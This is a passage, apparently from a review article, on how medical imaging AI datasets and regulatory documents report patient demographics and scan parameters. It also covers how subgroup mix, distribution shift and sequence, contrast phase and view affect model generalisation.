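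The figure for race or ethnicity was 17%. Carey, in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*, describes this as the share of "study participants" who reported it, but Yi and colleagues were counting datasets, so it more likely means four datasets out of 23. Those four could contain most of the patients or hardly any of them, so the share of patients could be very different from 17%.

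*From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites reviews in other specialties. One found 94 open eye-imaging datasets, with 507,724 images and 125 videos from 122,364 patients, mostly from Asia, North America and Europe. Another, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found major gaps in the documentation of more than 75% of the COVID-19 datasets that AI developers reused most. This doesn't mean COVID-19 datasets are worse documented than chest radiograph datasets in general, because a "major gap" could be a missing account of how the makers chose the patients or labelled the scans, while Yi and colleagues looked for specific demographic variables.

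The COVID-19 figure is worrying for another reason. It concerns the datasets that people used most, so poor documentation evidently didn't put developers off.

### Children and poorer countries

*Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets* reviewed 203 datasets and found that 33% had no metadata on patients' ages. Where ages were available, children were less than 2% of patients. This is one of the few surveys to measure both what datasets report and who their patients are.

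Children could be more common in the datasets that don't report ages. If those datasets held a third of all patients, and one in five of those patients was a child, children would make up about 8% of the total, roughly four times their share in the datasets that report ages. This seems unlikely, as the makers of a dataset with that many children would have good reason to say so, but the survey can't rule it out. AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets* reports that the researchers want age reporting to be mandatory for each patient. An age range of 0 to 90 sounds diverse even if the dataset has only two infants.

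Geographical coverage is easier to survey, because nearly every dataset comes with the name of its source hospital or country. In the table by Queiroz and colleagues, 19 of the 24 datasets each come from a single country. Ten of those are American, two are Indian, two are Brazilian and none are African. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from low- or middle-income countries. BHX, an Indian dataset in the table by Queiroz and colleagues, contains head CT scans but is mislabelled as MRI, so it does not contradict that finding.

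The "low- and middle-income" category is broad enough to include India, Brazil and China, which all have large hospitals with modern scanners and have produced public datasets. None of the single-country datasets in the table comes from a low-income country. Someone developing a model for rural clinics in Malawi would learn little from the presence of two Brazilian datasets.

Country is also a poor substitute for the other parameters. A Boston hospital may treat patients from dozens of countries, and a hospital in Delhi may treat mostly people who can pay. Country does suggest which diseases are common and how sick people are before they get a scan.

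### Copies and pretraining collections

A dataset that was well documented at release may no longer be by the time someone uses it. In *Copycats* (2024), Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues studied medical imaging datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing data and models. They found duplicates, vague licences and missing metadata, and many datasets had no permanent identifier to lead users back to the original.

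Information about patients and scans can be lost when someone copies a dataset and shares it again. For example, someone might download a dataset of chest radiographs, shrink the images to save space, sort them into folders called "pneumonia" and "normal", and upload only the folders. This keeps the images and labels but loses the spreadsheet with age, sex and view, and the next user may not know it existed. If the uploader also merged the training and test sets, that user can't separate them again and may test a model on patients it was trained on.

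Copies also complicate the surveys. A reviewer who reads the original web page will record that the dataset reports age, though many people use a copy that doesn't. Another reviewer, searching Kaggle, may count a copy without ages as a separate dataset with poor reporting.

Documentation can also improve after release, as CheXpert's did, and other researchers often publish new labels for old images or discover shortcuts in them. An ordinary survey becomes outdated when its datasets change in these ways, so *In the Picture*, also by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, proposes a living review. Its database links each dataset to later findings about it, so a user could see a problem discovered years after the original paper.

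Developers who pretrain on a hospital's own archive have more access to patient records, but their information can still be incomplete. In 2026, the developers of one neuroimaging model could link demographics for 155,064 of the 282,693 patients in their pretraining data, or 55%. The description of GreenRFM, a radiology foundation model from the same year, has a data table with some blank entries. The neuroimaging disclosure is more helpful because readers know that demographics are missing for 45% of the patients and can ask whether those patients differ from the rest, perhaps because their records were older or they were emergency cases. A blank entry could mean that the hospital never collected the information, that someone removed it, or that nobody looked for it.

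### Published tests of commercial products

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of products. It covers 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products, published up to November 2024. In each study, researchers tested the product on a separate group of patients, so the survey's figures describe test data, not the companies' training data.

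Walston and colleagues counted a study as reporting demographics if it gave the number of patients in at least two groups split by sex, age or race. 392 studies (72%) met this standard. Only 77 (14%) gave both the number of patients in each group and the product's performance on that group.

Sex was the most commonly reported characteristic. Of the 453 studies where comparing the sexes made sense (which excluded breast and prostate studies, among others), 366 gave the numbers of men and women, and 59 of those also gave results for each sex. Only 79 of the 545 studies gave numbers by age group, partly because a mean age and a range didn't count. Forty-five studies reported race or ethnicity, and eight of those gave both the numbers and the performance by group.

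The rule also distorts comparisons between specialties. Sex didn't count for breast imaging studies, so they had to report age groups or race to qualify as reporting demographics. The lower rate in breast imaging, 33% compared with 84% in lung imaging, may therefore not mean that breast researchers are less careful.

Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report performance by group. The odds rose by about 4% per year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise, so there may have been no change. It is too early to judge the recent guidelines by this result, because STANDING Together and the current version of CLAIM both date from 2024, and few authors could have used them before the search ended. Walston and colleagues also found no clear difference in this reporting between studies that the manufacturer had paid for and those it hadn't.

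To show why overall performance isn't enough, they calculated how badly a product could do on one group without the overall figure revealing it. They used sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the product detects. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity for the group is:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

If 100 patients have the disease and 47 of them are women, a product with 84% sensitivity misses 16 patients. If all 16 are women, the product has found 31 of the 47 women, or 66%, and all of the men. Asian patients made up 14% of patients in a typical study that reported race. A product with an overall sensitivity of 85% could miss every patient in a group of that size.

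Walston and colleagues set x to the group's share of everyone in the study. It should be the group's share of patients who have the disease, because sensitivity depends only on those patients. If women were 47% of the study but 35% of the diseased patients, the lowest possible sensitivity for women would be 54% instead of 66%. Their general point still holds, and is stronger for groups with fewer cases.

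The calculation gives a worst case, and real differences between groups are likely to be much smaller. To measure them, researchers need to publish results for each group and include enough patients in each. Walston and colleagues estimate that a tuberculosis study needs about 139 men and 139 women with the disease to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference in sensitivity, such as 95% for one sex and 85% for the other. If one patient in ten has tuberculosis, that means about 2,800 patients in total. They estimate that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined were probably too small. Publishing results by sex for those datasets would have improved the reporting but would not have settled whether the product works equally well for men and women.

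One author did the review's searching and selection, which could have introduced errors, and 135 of the 252 products had only a single study. Even so, it would take many errors to bring the 14% figure to a reassuring level.

### What regulators publish

Companies also describe their test data in documents for regulators. In the United States, the FDA publishes a short summary for most of the AI devices it authorises, and about three-quarters of those devices are for radiology.

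Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. They found race or ethnicity reported for 3.6% of the devices and patients' age for 18.4%. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed almost the same devices and found "demographic characteristics" reported for only 4.5%. This is lower than the 18.4% for age apparently because Lin and colleagues used the term to mean race and ethnicity. They break down all 31 devices in their 4.5% by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities.

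The same confusion affects the figures for 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 168 devices authorised that year. Its abstract gives 15.5% as the share with demographic data, but that figure covers only race or ethnicity. Sex appeared in 43.5% of the summaries, and 45.8% included sex, race or ethnicity. The 15.5% is an improvement in reporting over the 3.6% for earlier years. Whether the companies also tested their products on a wider range of patients is unknown, because the older summaries don't provide a baseline.

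Many of the clinical studies behind these products also lack information on sex and age. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, described a review of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Among those with a clinical performance study, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups.

A device's label should at least make clear which patients the device is for. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the intended-use statements of 948 devices and found that 59.6% did not mention age. Only 42 devices were specifically labelled for patients under 18, and five of those were exclusively for children. Another 102 had labels such as "all ages" or "adults and children", but none of these listed a registered clinical trial where a reader could check whether children had taken part.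 Such a label may be accurate about who can use the product, but a children's hospital would also need to know who was in the test data.

Japan's public documents contain even less. In *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026) examined the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that the Japanese regulator had approved by the end of 2024. For tests of the software on its own, 16 inserts gave no demographic information. Three gave the patients' nationality or country, and one concerned fetuses, so the age was obvious. None gave the numbers of men and women. Some tests were also very small, including one of 30 cases and another of 36.

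Twelve of the products also had a study in which doctors read scans with and without the software. The inserts for eleven of these products described how experienced the doctors were.

Race and ethnicity have the most comparable figures across the surveys:

| Documents | Number | Reporting race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Large datasets for foundation models | 24 | 17% |
| Public chest radiograph datasets | 23 | 17% |
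| Published tests of commercial products | 545 | 8% |
| FDA summaries, 1995–2023 | 692 | 3.6% |
| FDA summaries, 2024 | 168 | 15.5% |
| Japanese package inserts | 20 | 15% (nationality or country) |

Reporting of sex varies much more between types of document. The rate was 81% in the published studies, 43.5% in the 2024 FDA summaries and zero in the Japanese inserts. The products and years differ, but Japanese companies are unlikely to be the only ones that didn't know the sex of their patients. The gap more likely arises because journals expect a table of patient characteristics, which package inserts have no place for. Low figures for regulatory documents may therefore reflect the document's format more than what the company knows.

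The same caution applies to the FDA's public records, because FDA reviewers may have seen patients' ages and ethnicities that the public can't. When the FDA added 211 devices to its public list in July 2025, it left out most of the information in the companies' applications, Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) found clinical testing in the summaries of 208 out of 717 radiology devices, but they also warn that companies may have done tests that the summaries omit. Any such unpublished information doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy a product, because the hospital can't see the application either.

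In the newest review of FDA devices, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices authorised up to December 2025. Only 2.5% had a link to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay (2026). The headline figures don't cover demographic reporting, but trial records, unlike the summaries, list who could not take part. A third of the radiology trials excluded pregnant patients, and nearly all the trials excluded children, according to a commentator in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. When a trial excluded children, readers know that it included none, which they can't infer from a summary that doesn't mention children. The company may still have used children's scans elsewhere.

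### The missing counts of scan parameters

Nearly all these surveys focus on patients. The form Walston and colleagues filled in for each study had fields for sex, age, race, organ and modality, but none for scanner, sequence, view or contrast phase. Their results would therefore be the same whether or not a study described its MRI protocol.

A few product documents do report details of scanners and test sites. Khunte and colleagues examined FDA summaries for 151 imaging products cleared between 2008 and 2021, a review covered in AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* Six summaries (4%) gave the participants' demographics and eight (5.3%) gave the specifications of the imaging machines. Lin and colleagues found the locations of the test sites for 18.4% of their 691 devices. In Japan, Kikuchi and colleagues found that four of the 20 package inserts named the scanner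 manufacturers, and three of those gave separate results for each manufacturer. The sample is small, but they found no breakdown of the software's own performance by any other characteristic.

None of these surveys gives a reporting rate for sequence, view or contrast phase. One reason may be that a survey of all radiology would need a different form for each modality, because these details, unlike a patient's age, don't apply to every scan. Only MRI has sequences, for example, and contrast phase is irrelevant to an ordinary chest radiograph. Another may be that many of the reviewers were interested in fairness between groups of people and chose their categories accordingly.

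Reporting of these parameters could well be better than reporting of race, because researchers often describe how they made their scans so that other teams can repeat the work. It could also be worse in the regulatory summaries, which usually omit even the scanner. At least for products, this would be fairly easy to check. A reviewer could go back to the 90 MRI studies and 215 CT studies that Walston and colleagues collected and count how many name the sequences or the contrast phase, and how many give the number of patients for each.

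Yi led the 2022 review of demographics in chest radiograph datasets. In a later commentary, he and his co-authors recommend that dataset makers also collect the view, the hospital site, the scanner's brand and model, and whether the patient was staying in hospital, as Carey reports. They want this information because a model could use any of these features as a shortcut, and a researcher who has only the patients' age and sex could not check for this.

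## How dataset composition affects generalisation in theory

Even if a dataset's makers reported everything the guidelines ask for, readers at another hospital would still have to work out an expected error rate from the counts. They could use statistical theory to do this, but they would also need the model's results.

### Error as a weighted average

A model's error rate at a hospital is the average of its error rates in the subgroups, weighted by each subgroup's share of the hospital's patients. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write this as:

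R = Σ γ_g · R_g

Here γ_g is subgroup g's share of the patients and R_g is the model's error within that subgroup. Suppose a model misreads 5% of venous-phase CT scans and 20% of scans without contrast. At a hospital where 90% of scans are venous and 10% have no contrast, its error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. At a hospital with a 40:60 mix, the same model's error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%, more than twice as high.

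Under this formula, the highest overall error that any mix of subgroups can produce is the error in the worst subgroup, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Change is Hard*. In this example that is 20%, which occurs at a hospital that never uses contrast.

The formula works for any measure that averages over patients. For sensitivity, each subgroup's share has to be its share of the diseased patients. The formula doesn't work for AUC, which compares pairs of patients, including pairs from different subgroups. A model could rank patients perfectly within each subgroup and still rank them badly overall if it gave every venous scan a higher score than every scan without contrast.

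This assumes that the error within each subgroup is the same at both hospitals, which can easily be false. Suppose the model misreads 10% of non-contrast scans from new scanners and 40% of those from old ones. If a third of the first hospital's non-contrast scans come from old scanners, its error on non-contrast scans is 20%. If two thirds do at the second hospital, the error there is 30%, and the total error for the 40:60 mix is 20% instead of 14%. Dividing the subgroups further by scanner would fix the calculation, but somebody has to know that the scanner matters, and each division leaves fewer patients per subgroup.

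Some differences between patients are harder to use for dividing a dataset into groups. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of regions that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. The patients may match on age, sex and scanner, yet the disease looks different in their scans.

### The mix in the training data

The formula describes a finished model. A different training mix would change the subgroup errors themselves, and theory is much less exact about how. Rolf and colleagues propose an approximation:

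R_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

The first term shrinks as the number of training examples from the subgroup, n_g, grows. The second shrinks as the total number of examples, n, grows, because the model also learns from patients in other subgroups. The last term, δ_g, stays the same however much data is added, perhaps because the disease is invisible on some scans. A diversity table gives n_g and n, but estimating the constants requires training models on different amounts and mixes of data. The approximation only applies above some minimum number of examples per subgroup.

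The best training set may therefore have a different mix of patients from the hospital. If the constants are the same for both subgroups and p is 1, overall error is lowest when each subgroup's share of the training data is proportional to the square root of its share of the hospital's patients. For a hospital with a 90:10 mix, the best training mix is 75:25, so a dataset that mirrored the hospital would contain too few patients from the smaller subgroup.

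Sometimes the mix hardly matters. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, consider a pretrained model that converts each scan into a list of numbers, its representation. Finetuning then trains only the last layer, which converts the representation into a diagnosis. They use ε for an upper limit on how far apart two subgroups' representations are among patients with the same label, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If two models differ only in the subgroup mix of their finetuning data, then:

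difference in accuracy on a subgroup ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and the models' overall accuracies are one percentage point apart, their accuracies on either subgroup can differ by at most five points. This limit holds for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy patients, but it can fail for ordinary accuracy if the disease is more common in one subgroup. A large ε doesn't prove that the mix matters, because the inequality gives only an upper limit. A developer can't estimate ε from patient counts and has to run the pretrained model on labelled scans from both subgroups.

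### Shifts in inputs, prevalence and labels

Machine-learning theory classifies distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, but a given image still has the same chance of showing disease. In a label shift, or prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but diseased patients look the same as before. In a concept shift, the relation between image and label changes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that naming a shift achieves little unless the part assumed to stay the same actually does.

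Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, adapt these categories to scans:

| Shift | What changes | Example | What reported parameters can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients' anatomy | Older patients | Much of it, through age, sex and comorbidity |
| Acquisition | How a scan depicts the same anatomy | A different scanner | Much of it, through scanner, sequence, view and phase |
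| Prevalence | How common the disease is | A screening clinic instead of a cancer centre | Diagnosis counts suggest it, if both sites label alike |
| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the body | Later referral | Little, unless the data include disease stage |
| Annotation | Which label an image gets | "Uncertain" now counts as positive | Nothing from counts; the labelling rules may reveal it |

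Population shift is the mildest of these shifts. A model that has learned the right relation between image and label stays valid for new patients, as long as the training data included patients like them.

A hospital can correct for a prevalence shift if it knows its own prevalence. If a model detects 90% of diseased patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones, half of its alarms are correct when 10% of patients have the disease, but only about 8% are correct when 1% have it. The AUC is the same in both cases because it measures only how well the model ranks diseased patients above healthy ones. Accuracy can change with prevalence, which makes it a poor way to compare subgroups. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found significant differences in accuracy between subgroups of patients with skin lesions, but no significant differences in AUC. They attribute the accuracy gaps mainly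 to how common malignant lesions were in each subgroup.

Manifestation and annotation shifts are worse, because the relation the model learned no longer holds. An annotation shift can also look like a prevalence shift in the label counts, as with the two ways of counting "uncertain" pneumonia labels in CheXpert Plus. Jones and colleagues argue that this problem is general, since different causes can produce identical data. The remedy depends on the cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that methods that work for acquisition shift fail under prevalence shift.

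The closest that theory comes to "deriving" generalisation, as Tariq and colleagues put it, is an inequality by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao reproduces:

error at new hospital ≤ error at old hospital + ½d + λ

The distance d measures how much the disagreement between models of a given type differs between the two hospitals' images. λ is the lowest combined error that any single model of that type could achieve at the two hospitals. If a model's error at the old hospital is 5%, half of d is 10 points and λ is 3 points, its error at the new hospital is at most 18%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out proofs that a small d alone or a small λ alone doesn't guarantee success, even if the relation between image and label is stable. A diversity table doesn't contain d or λ. Estimating d requires images from both hospitals, and estimating λ also requires labels from the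 new one.

### Subgroups with no data

Zhao gives a short proof that training data guarantee nothing about a model's performance on a subgroup missing from them. Applied to contrast phase, the proof starts with a training set that has no arterial scans and two possible worlds that are identical except that a certain bright spot on arterial scans means cancer in one and a harmless growth in the other. The training data are the same in both worlds, so training produces the same model, and its answer for scans with that spot must be wrong in one world. If every arterial scan had opposite labels in the two worlds, the model's error rates on arterial scans would add up to 100%, so at least one would be 50% or more.

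Real anatomy is less arbitrary than the proof allows. Tumours look fairly similar in different phases, so a model may well succeed on a phase it never trained on. But the proof shows that success is not guaranteed, so somebody has to test the model.

A gap in the test data is a separate problem from a gap in the training data. If arterial scans are missing only from the training data, a test can still measure the error on them, but if they are missing from the test data too, the overall error can only be narrowed to a range. For example, if 90% of a hospital's scans are venous, with 5% error, and 10% are arterial, with unknown error, the overall error could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. A phase that is missing from the finetuning data may still have been common in the pretraining data.

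### Equal totals, different datasets

As with the arterial and venous scans in the earlier example, separate totals can hide a missing subgroup. Here the totals for sex and contrast are the same in two datasets of 1,000 CT scans, one per patient:

| | A: contrast | A: no contrast | B: contrast | B: no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 250 | 250 | 500 | 0 |
| Men | 250 | 250 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

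In dataset B, only women received contrast. From the totals alone, the number of women scanned without contrast could be anything from 0 to 500.

Dataset B also makes subgroup results ambiguous. If a model misreads 5% of the women's scans and 20% of the men's, it also misreads 5% of the contrast scans and 20% of the non-contrast scans, because they are the same scans. Nobody could tell from B whether sex or contrast explains the difference. A hospital that scans women without contrast might see an error rate of 5%, 20% or something else. In dataset A, the developer could compare women with and without contrast.

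A cross-tabulation would show the empty cells, but the number of cells grows quickly. Two sexes, four age groups, three contrast phases and five scanners make 120 combinations, so 1,000 patients would average about eight per cell. Sutariya and Petersen's software for testing models lets the user set a minimum subgroup size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. A curator could similarly limit the combinations by publishing tables for pairs of parameters, each split by diagnosis.

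### How added variety creates a shortcut

The split by diagnosis is important because a model can use a parameter that correlates with the diagnosis as a shortcut. In a dataset of 1,000 contrast CT scans, half of them from patients with cancer, contrast cannot help predict cancer because every scan has it. If 1,000 non-contrast scans from a screening programme are added, of which 50 show cancer, the dataset looks more diverse, but contrast now correlates with cancer. It is present in 500 of the 550 cancer scans and 500 of the 1,450 others. A model that only recognised contrast would reach an AUC of 0.78 on the combined data, but 0.5 within either type of scan.

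Combining data from different hospitals can have the same effect. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists how common each disease is in four chest radiograph datasets. Fluid in the lungs (oedema) appears in 26% of CheXpert images and 1.2% of images in PadChest, a Spanish dataset. If a developer combined 10,000 images from each, about 95% of the oedema cases would come from CheXpert. A model could then score well by recognising which images came from CheXpert, but it would tend to miss oedema in PadChest's patients and raise false alarms for CheXpert's healthy ones. Adding data from a second hospital lowered the worst-off group's accuracy in 43% of the settings Compton and colleagues tried.

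A shortcut also requires that the model can detect the parameter in the image, because otherwise it can't apply a different rule to each group. Some parameters are far easier to detect than others. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained models to recognise patients' sex and got an AUC of 0.98 or more on chest radiographs, but only 0.64 on photographs of the back of the eye. Models that distinguished white from non-white patients on chest radiographs had an AUC of about 0.94 to 0.95.

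Curators can create a link between image features and disease that did not exist in any of the hospitals the scans came from. If they keep every sharp scan but only the blurred scans that show a rare disease, every blurred scan in the dataset will show that disease. Castro and colleagues describe this as selection that depends on both image and label, and say it is hard to undo without knowing exactly how the curators chose the scans.

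Not every link with the diagnosis is a shortcut, though. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and Jones and colleagues argue that a model should use signs of age when predicting it. A cross-tabulation can show a link between age and diagnosis, but not whether the link will hold at a new hospital. Zhao points out that if the link is equally strong at every training hospital, nothing in the training data marks it as unreliable.

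### How many patients a subgroup needs

Even a subgroup with some data may have too little to give a useful result. If a model finds 9 of 10 cancers in a subgroup, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another ten patients could easily give 70% or 100%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The simplest formula gives 71% to 109% here, and nothing can have a sensitivity of 109%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a measured proportion p among n patients, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

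[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 60% to 98% for 9 out of 10, and about 83% to 94% for 90 out of 100. The first result could come from a model that misses two cancers in five or from one that misses almost none.

Confidence intervals usually narrow with the square root of the number of patients, so halving the width takes about four times as many. Sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the disease, which is why the tuberculosis studies that Walston and colleagues considered would need thousands of patients in total. The number needed also depends on the measure. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 24 imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases.

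Testing many subgroups raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% even when the model works equally well for everyone. The usual corrections require stronger evidence for each comparison, as in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), so real problems in small subgroups become harder to confirm.

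Even a very large dataset can include too few patients from some subgroups to give clear results for them. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used records of more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to find patients for whom two models disagreed. The estimate for a subgroup defined by both age and heart disease was high but too uncertain to act on. Only the broader heart-disease subgroup was large enough for a clear result.

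### What a reader can infer from a diversity table

Without subgroup results, readers can infer very little from a diversity table about performance elsewhere. If the developer of the earlier model had published only its 6.5% error and the 90:10 mix of venous and non-contrast scans, the errors could all be on venous scans, for an error rate of 7.2% there and zero on the rest, or all on non-contrast scans, for an error rate of 65%. The expected error at the hospital with the 40:60 mix could therefore be anything from 3% to 39%. If the table describes only the training data and there are no test results, the hospital can't calculate even that range. It can still use the table to see which of its scans are rare in the dataset, and so which to test first.

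With subgroup results, the reader can calculate the 14% error for the hospital with the 40:60 mix, if the error within each subgroup stays the same. The precision depends on the test set. If the developer tested 900 venous and 100 non-contrast scans, the 95% interval is roughly 5% to 8% for a hospital with the 90:10 mix and 9% to 19% for the one with the 40:60 mix. The second interval is wider because it depends mostly on the 100 non-contrast scans.

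A cross-tabulation shows which combinations have no patients, so that readers don't apply an average to women scanned without contrast when the dataset has none. If it includes diagnosis, it also shows which parameters a model could use as shortcuts. To find out whether the model uses one, the developer has to test it within a single cell, for example by calculating the AUC on contrast scans alone. If the developer also publishes the error for each cell, a hospital can apply the formula to its own counts cell by cell. The hospital would still need to check a sample of its own scans for differences that the table doesn't record, such as later referral or a different labelling rule.

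## Training experiments that vary sequence, view, contrast and scanner

Theory can show that a model may fail on scans unlike its training data, but not how badly. Researchers can measure this by training the same network on different sets of scans and testing each version on other scans. Any consistent difference in scores then comes from the training data, but not necessarily from the scan property the researchers meant to vary, because scans of different types often come from different patients or in different numbers.

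Most of these experiments use segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ, vessel or tumour. The usual score is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 · (volume shared by both outlines) / (sum of their volumes)

A Dice score of 1 means the model's outline matches the expert's exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. If each outline encloses 10 ml and they share 8 ml, the score is 0.8.

### MRI sequence

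Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CrossPan*, compared sequences on 1,386 MRI scans of the pancreas from eight centres. Of these, 463 were T1-weighted with contrast, 737 were T2-weighted and 186 were out-of-phase, a variant of T1-weighted imaging that suppresses the signal from fat. They trained nnU-Net, a standard segmentation network, on different combinations. Its Dice scores were:

| Test scans | Trained on the same sequence | Trained on the other of T1 and T2 | Trained on the other one plus out-of-phase |
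|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.835 | 0.009 | 0.326 |
| T2 | 0.863 | 0.0003 | 0.161 |

The model trained on T1 scans detected almost nothing on T2 scans. Six other networks did little better, with no score above 0.02. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the pancreas being darker than the surrounding fat on their T1 scans but brighter on T2. They also tried five training methods meant to improve performance on unfamiliar data. The best raised the Dice score from 0.0003 to 0.0013, a statistically significant improvement but too small to be useful.

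Adding out-of-phase scans helped a good deal. The training data included only about 130 of them, so their variety probably mattered more than their number. A single model trained on all three sequences had an overall Dice of 0.82, slightly below the average of 0.84 for three separate models, weighted by number of scans. Another network, U-Mamba, did slightly better when trained on all three sequences together. In these experiments, varied training data therefore prevented a collapse in performance with little loss in overall Dice.

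Hospital differences could explain part of these results, since the sequences can't all come from the same patients. Peng and colleagues therefore tested their models on AMOS, a public dataset from other hospitals. The T1 model scored 0.816 there, almost as high as on its own test scans, and the T2 model scored 0.013. These scores would be strong evidence that sequence matters more than hospital if the AMOS scans were known to be mostly T1, but the dataset doesn't include sequence labels. Peng and colleagues inferred from the scores that the scans mostly resemble T1.

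They also finetuned TotalSegmentator, which had been pretrained on many MRI scans. Finetuning on T1 scans raised its T1 score from 0.474 to 0.840 but lowered its T2 score from 0.152 to 0.002. A narrow finetuning dataset can remove an ability that a model gained in pretraining. This supports Tariq and colleagues' request that authors describe each stage separately, because a description of the pretraining data alone would have been misleading.

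Differences between sequences are smaller in brain tumour segmentation, at least when a model is trained and tested on the same sequence. In *On the Role of MRI Sequences in Cross-Dataset Generalization*, Zan Grande, Pitol and colleagues (2026) used two datasets from the Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) challenge, with 369 cases from 2020 and about 1,350 from 2024. They trained one model per sequence on one dataset and tested it on the same sequence in the other. The sequences were T1, T1 with contrast, T2 and FLAIR, a T2-type sequence that darkens fluid.

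On the 2024 scans, a FLAIR model trained on the 2020 dataset scored 0.582, compared with 0.783 for one trained on the 2024 dataset. T2 lost only 12 points, from 0.742 to 0.623. A FLAIR model trained on the 2024 dataset lost about one point on the 2020 scans. The figures support Zan Grande and colleagues' conclusion that FLAIR generalises best only in this second direction. Besides using different scanners, the 2020 dataset covers patients who had not yet had surgery, whereas the 2024 dataset covers patients who had already been treated and is nearly four times as large.

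BraTS supplies all four sequences for every patient, but many hospitals don't. The single-sequence models give some idea of how much accuracy a hospital loses with only one. On the smallest quarter of tumours, the Dice was 0.49 for FLAIR and 0.26 for plain T1. On the largest quarter, it was 0.85 and 0.81, so in a dataset of large tumours the choice of sequence would seem to matter very little. A model trained on all four sequences but given only three may do worse than a model trained on one, because it relies on an input that is now blank.

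### Contrast phase

Experiments on contrast phase can hold the patient constant, because one examination often captures several phases. Ceballos Arroyo, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Robust automatic brain vessel segmentation in 3D CTA scans*, used head CT examinations that take up to 19 images in a minute as contrast passes through the brain. They trained one nnU-Net on 29 images from the peak arterial phase, one on 29 images from the peak venous phase, and one on 110 images from all phases. All three used the same 29 patients and the same vessel outlines.

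The model trained on venous-phase images found 81% of vein volume in venous-phase images of new patients, but only 1% in early arterial images. The comparison is a little unfair because the veins contain almost no contrast that early, and a radiologist would struggle too. More usefully, the model trained on all phases often beat the single-phase models even on their own phase. However, it had nearly four times as many training images. Training it on 29 images spread across the phases would have separated the effect of variety from that of quantity. The measure also ignores false positives, so marking too much tissue as vessel would not lower a model's score.

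In breast MRI, *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026) describes two tumour segmentation models trained on the same collection, one on images taken before contrast injection and one on images taken after it. On pre-contrast images, the pre-contrast model had a Dice of 0.49 and the post-contrast model 0.17, so training on the wrong phase lowered Dice by 0.32. Even the pre-contrast model missed much of the tumour, because some of the information only appears after contrast is injected.

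Neither experiment covers liver tumours, for which contrast phase matters most to radiologists. For organs, *Pseudo-Label Guided Multi-Contrast Generalization for Non-Contrast Organ-Aware Segmentation* (2022) describes a dataset of 56 patients, each with a venous-phase CT, a non-contrast CT and outlines of 12 abdominal structures. Such pairs let researchers change the phase while keeping the anatomy almost the same.

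### View

The evidence on radiographic views is older and less direct. In *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays* (2018), separate models for back-to-front (PA), front-to-back (AP) and lateral images had mean AUCs of 0.702, 0.655 and 0.706. AP images mostly come from intensive care, so the patients differed as well as the view, and the lower AUC doesn't show that AP images are less informative.

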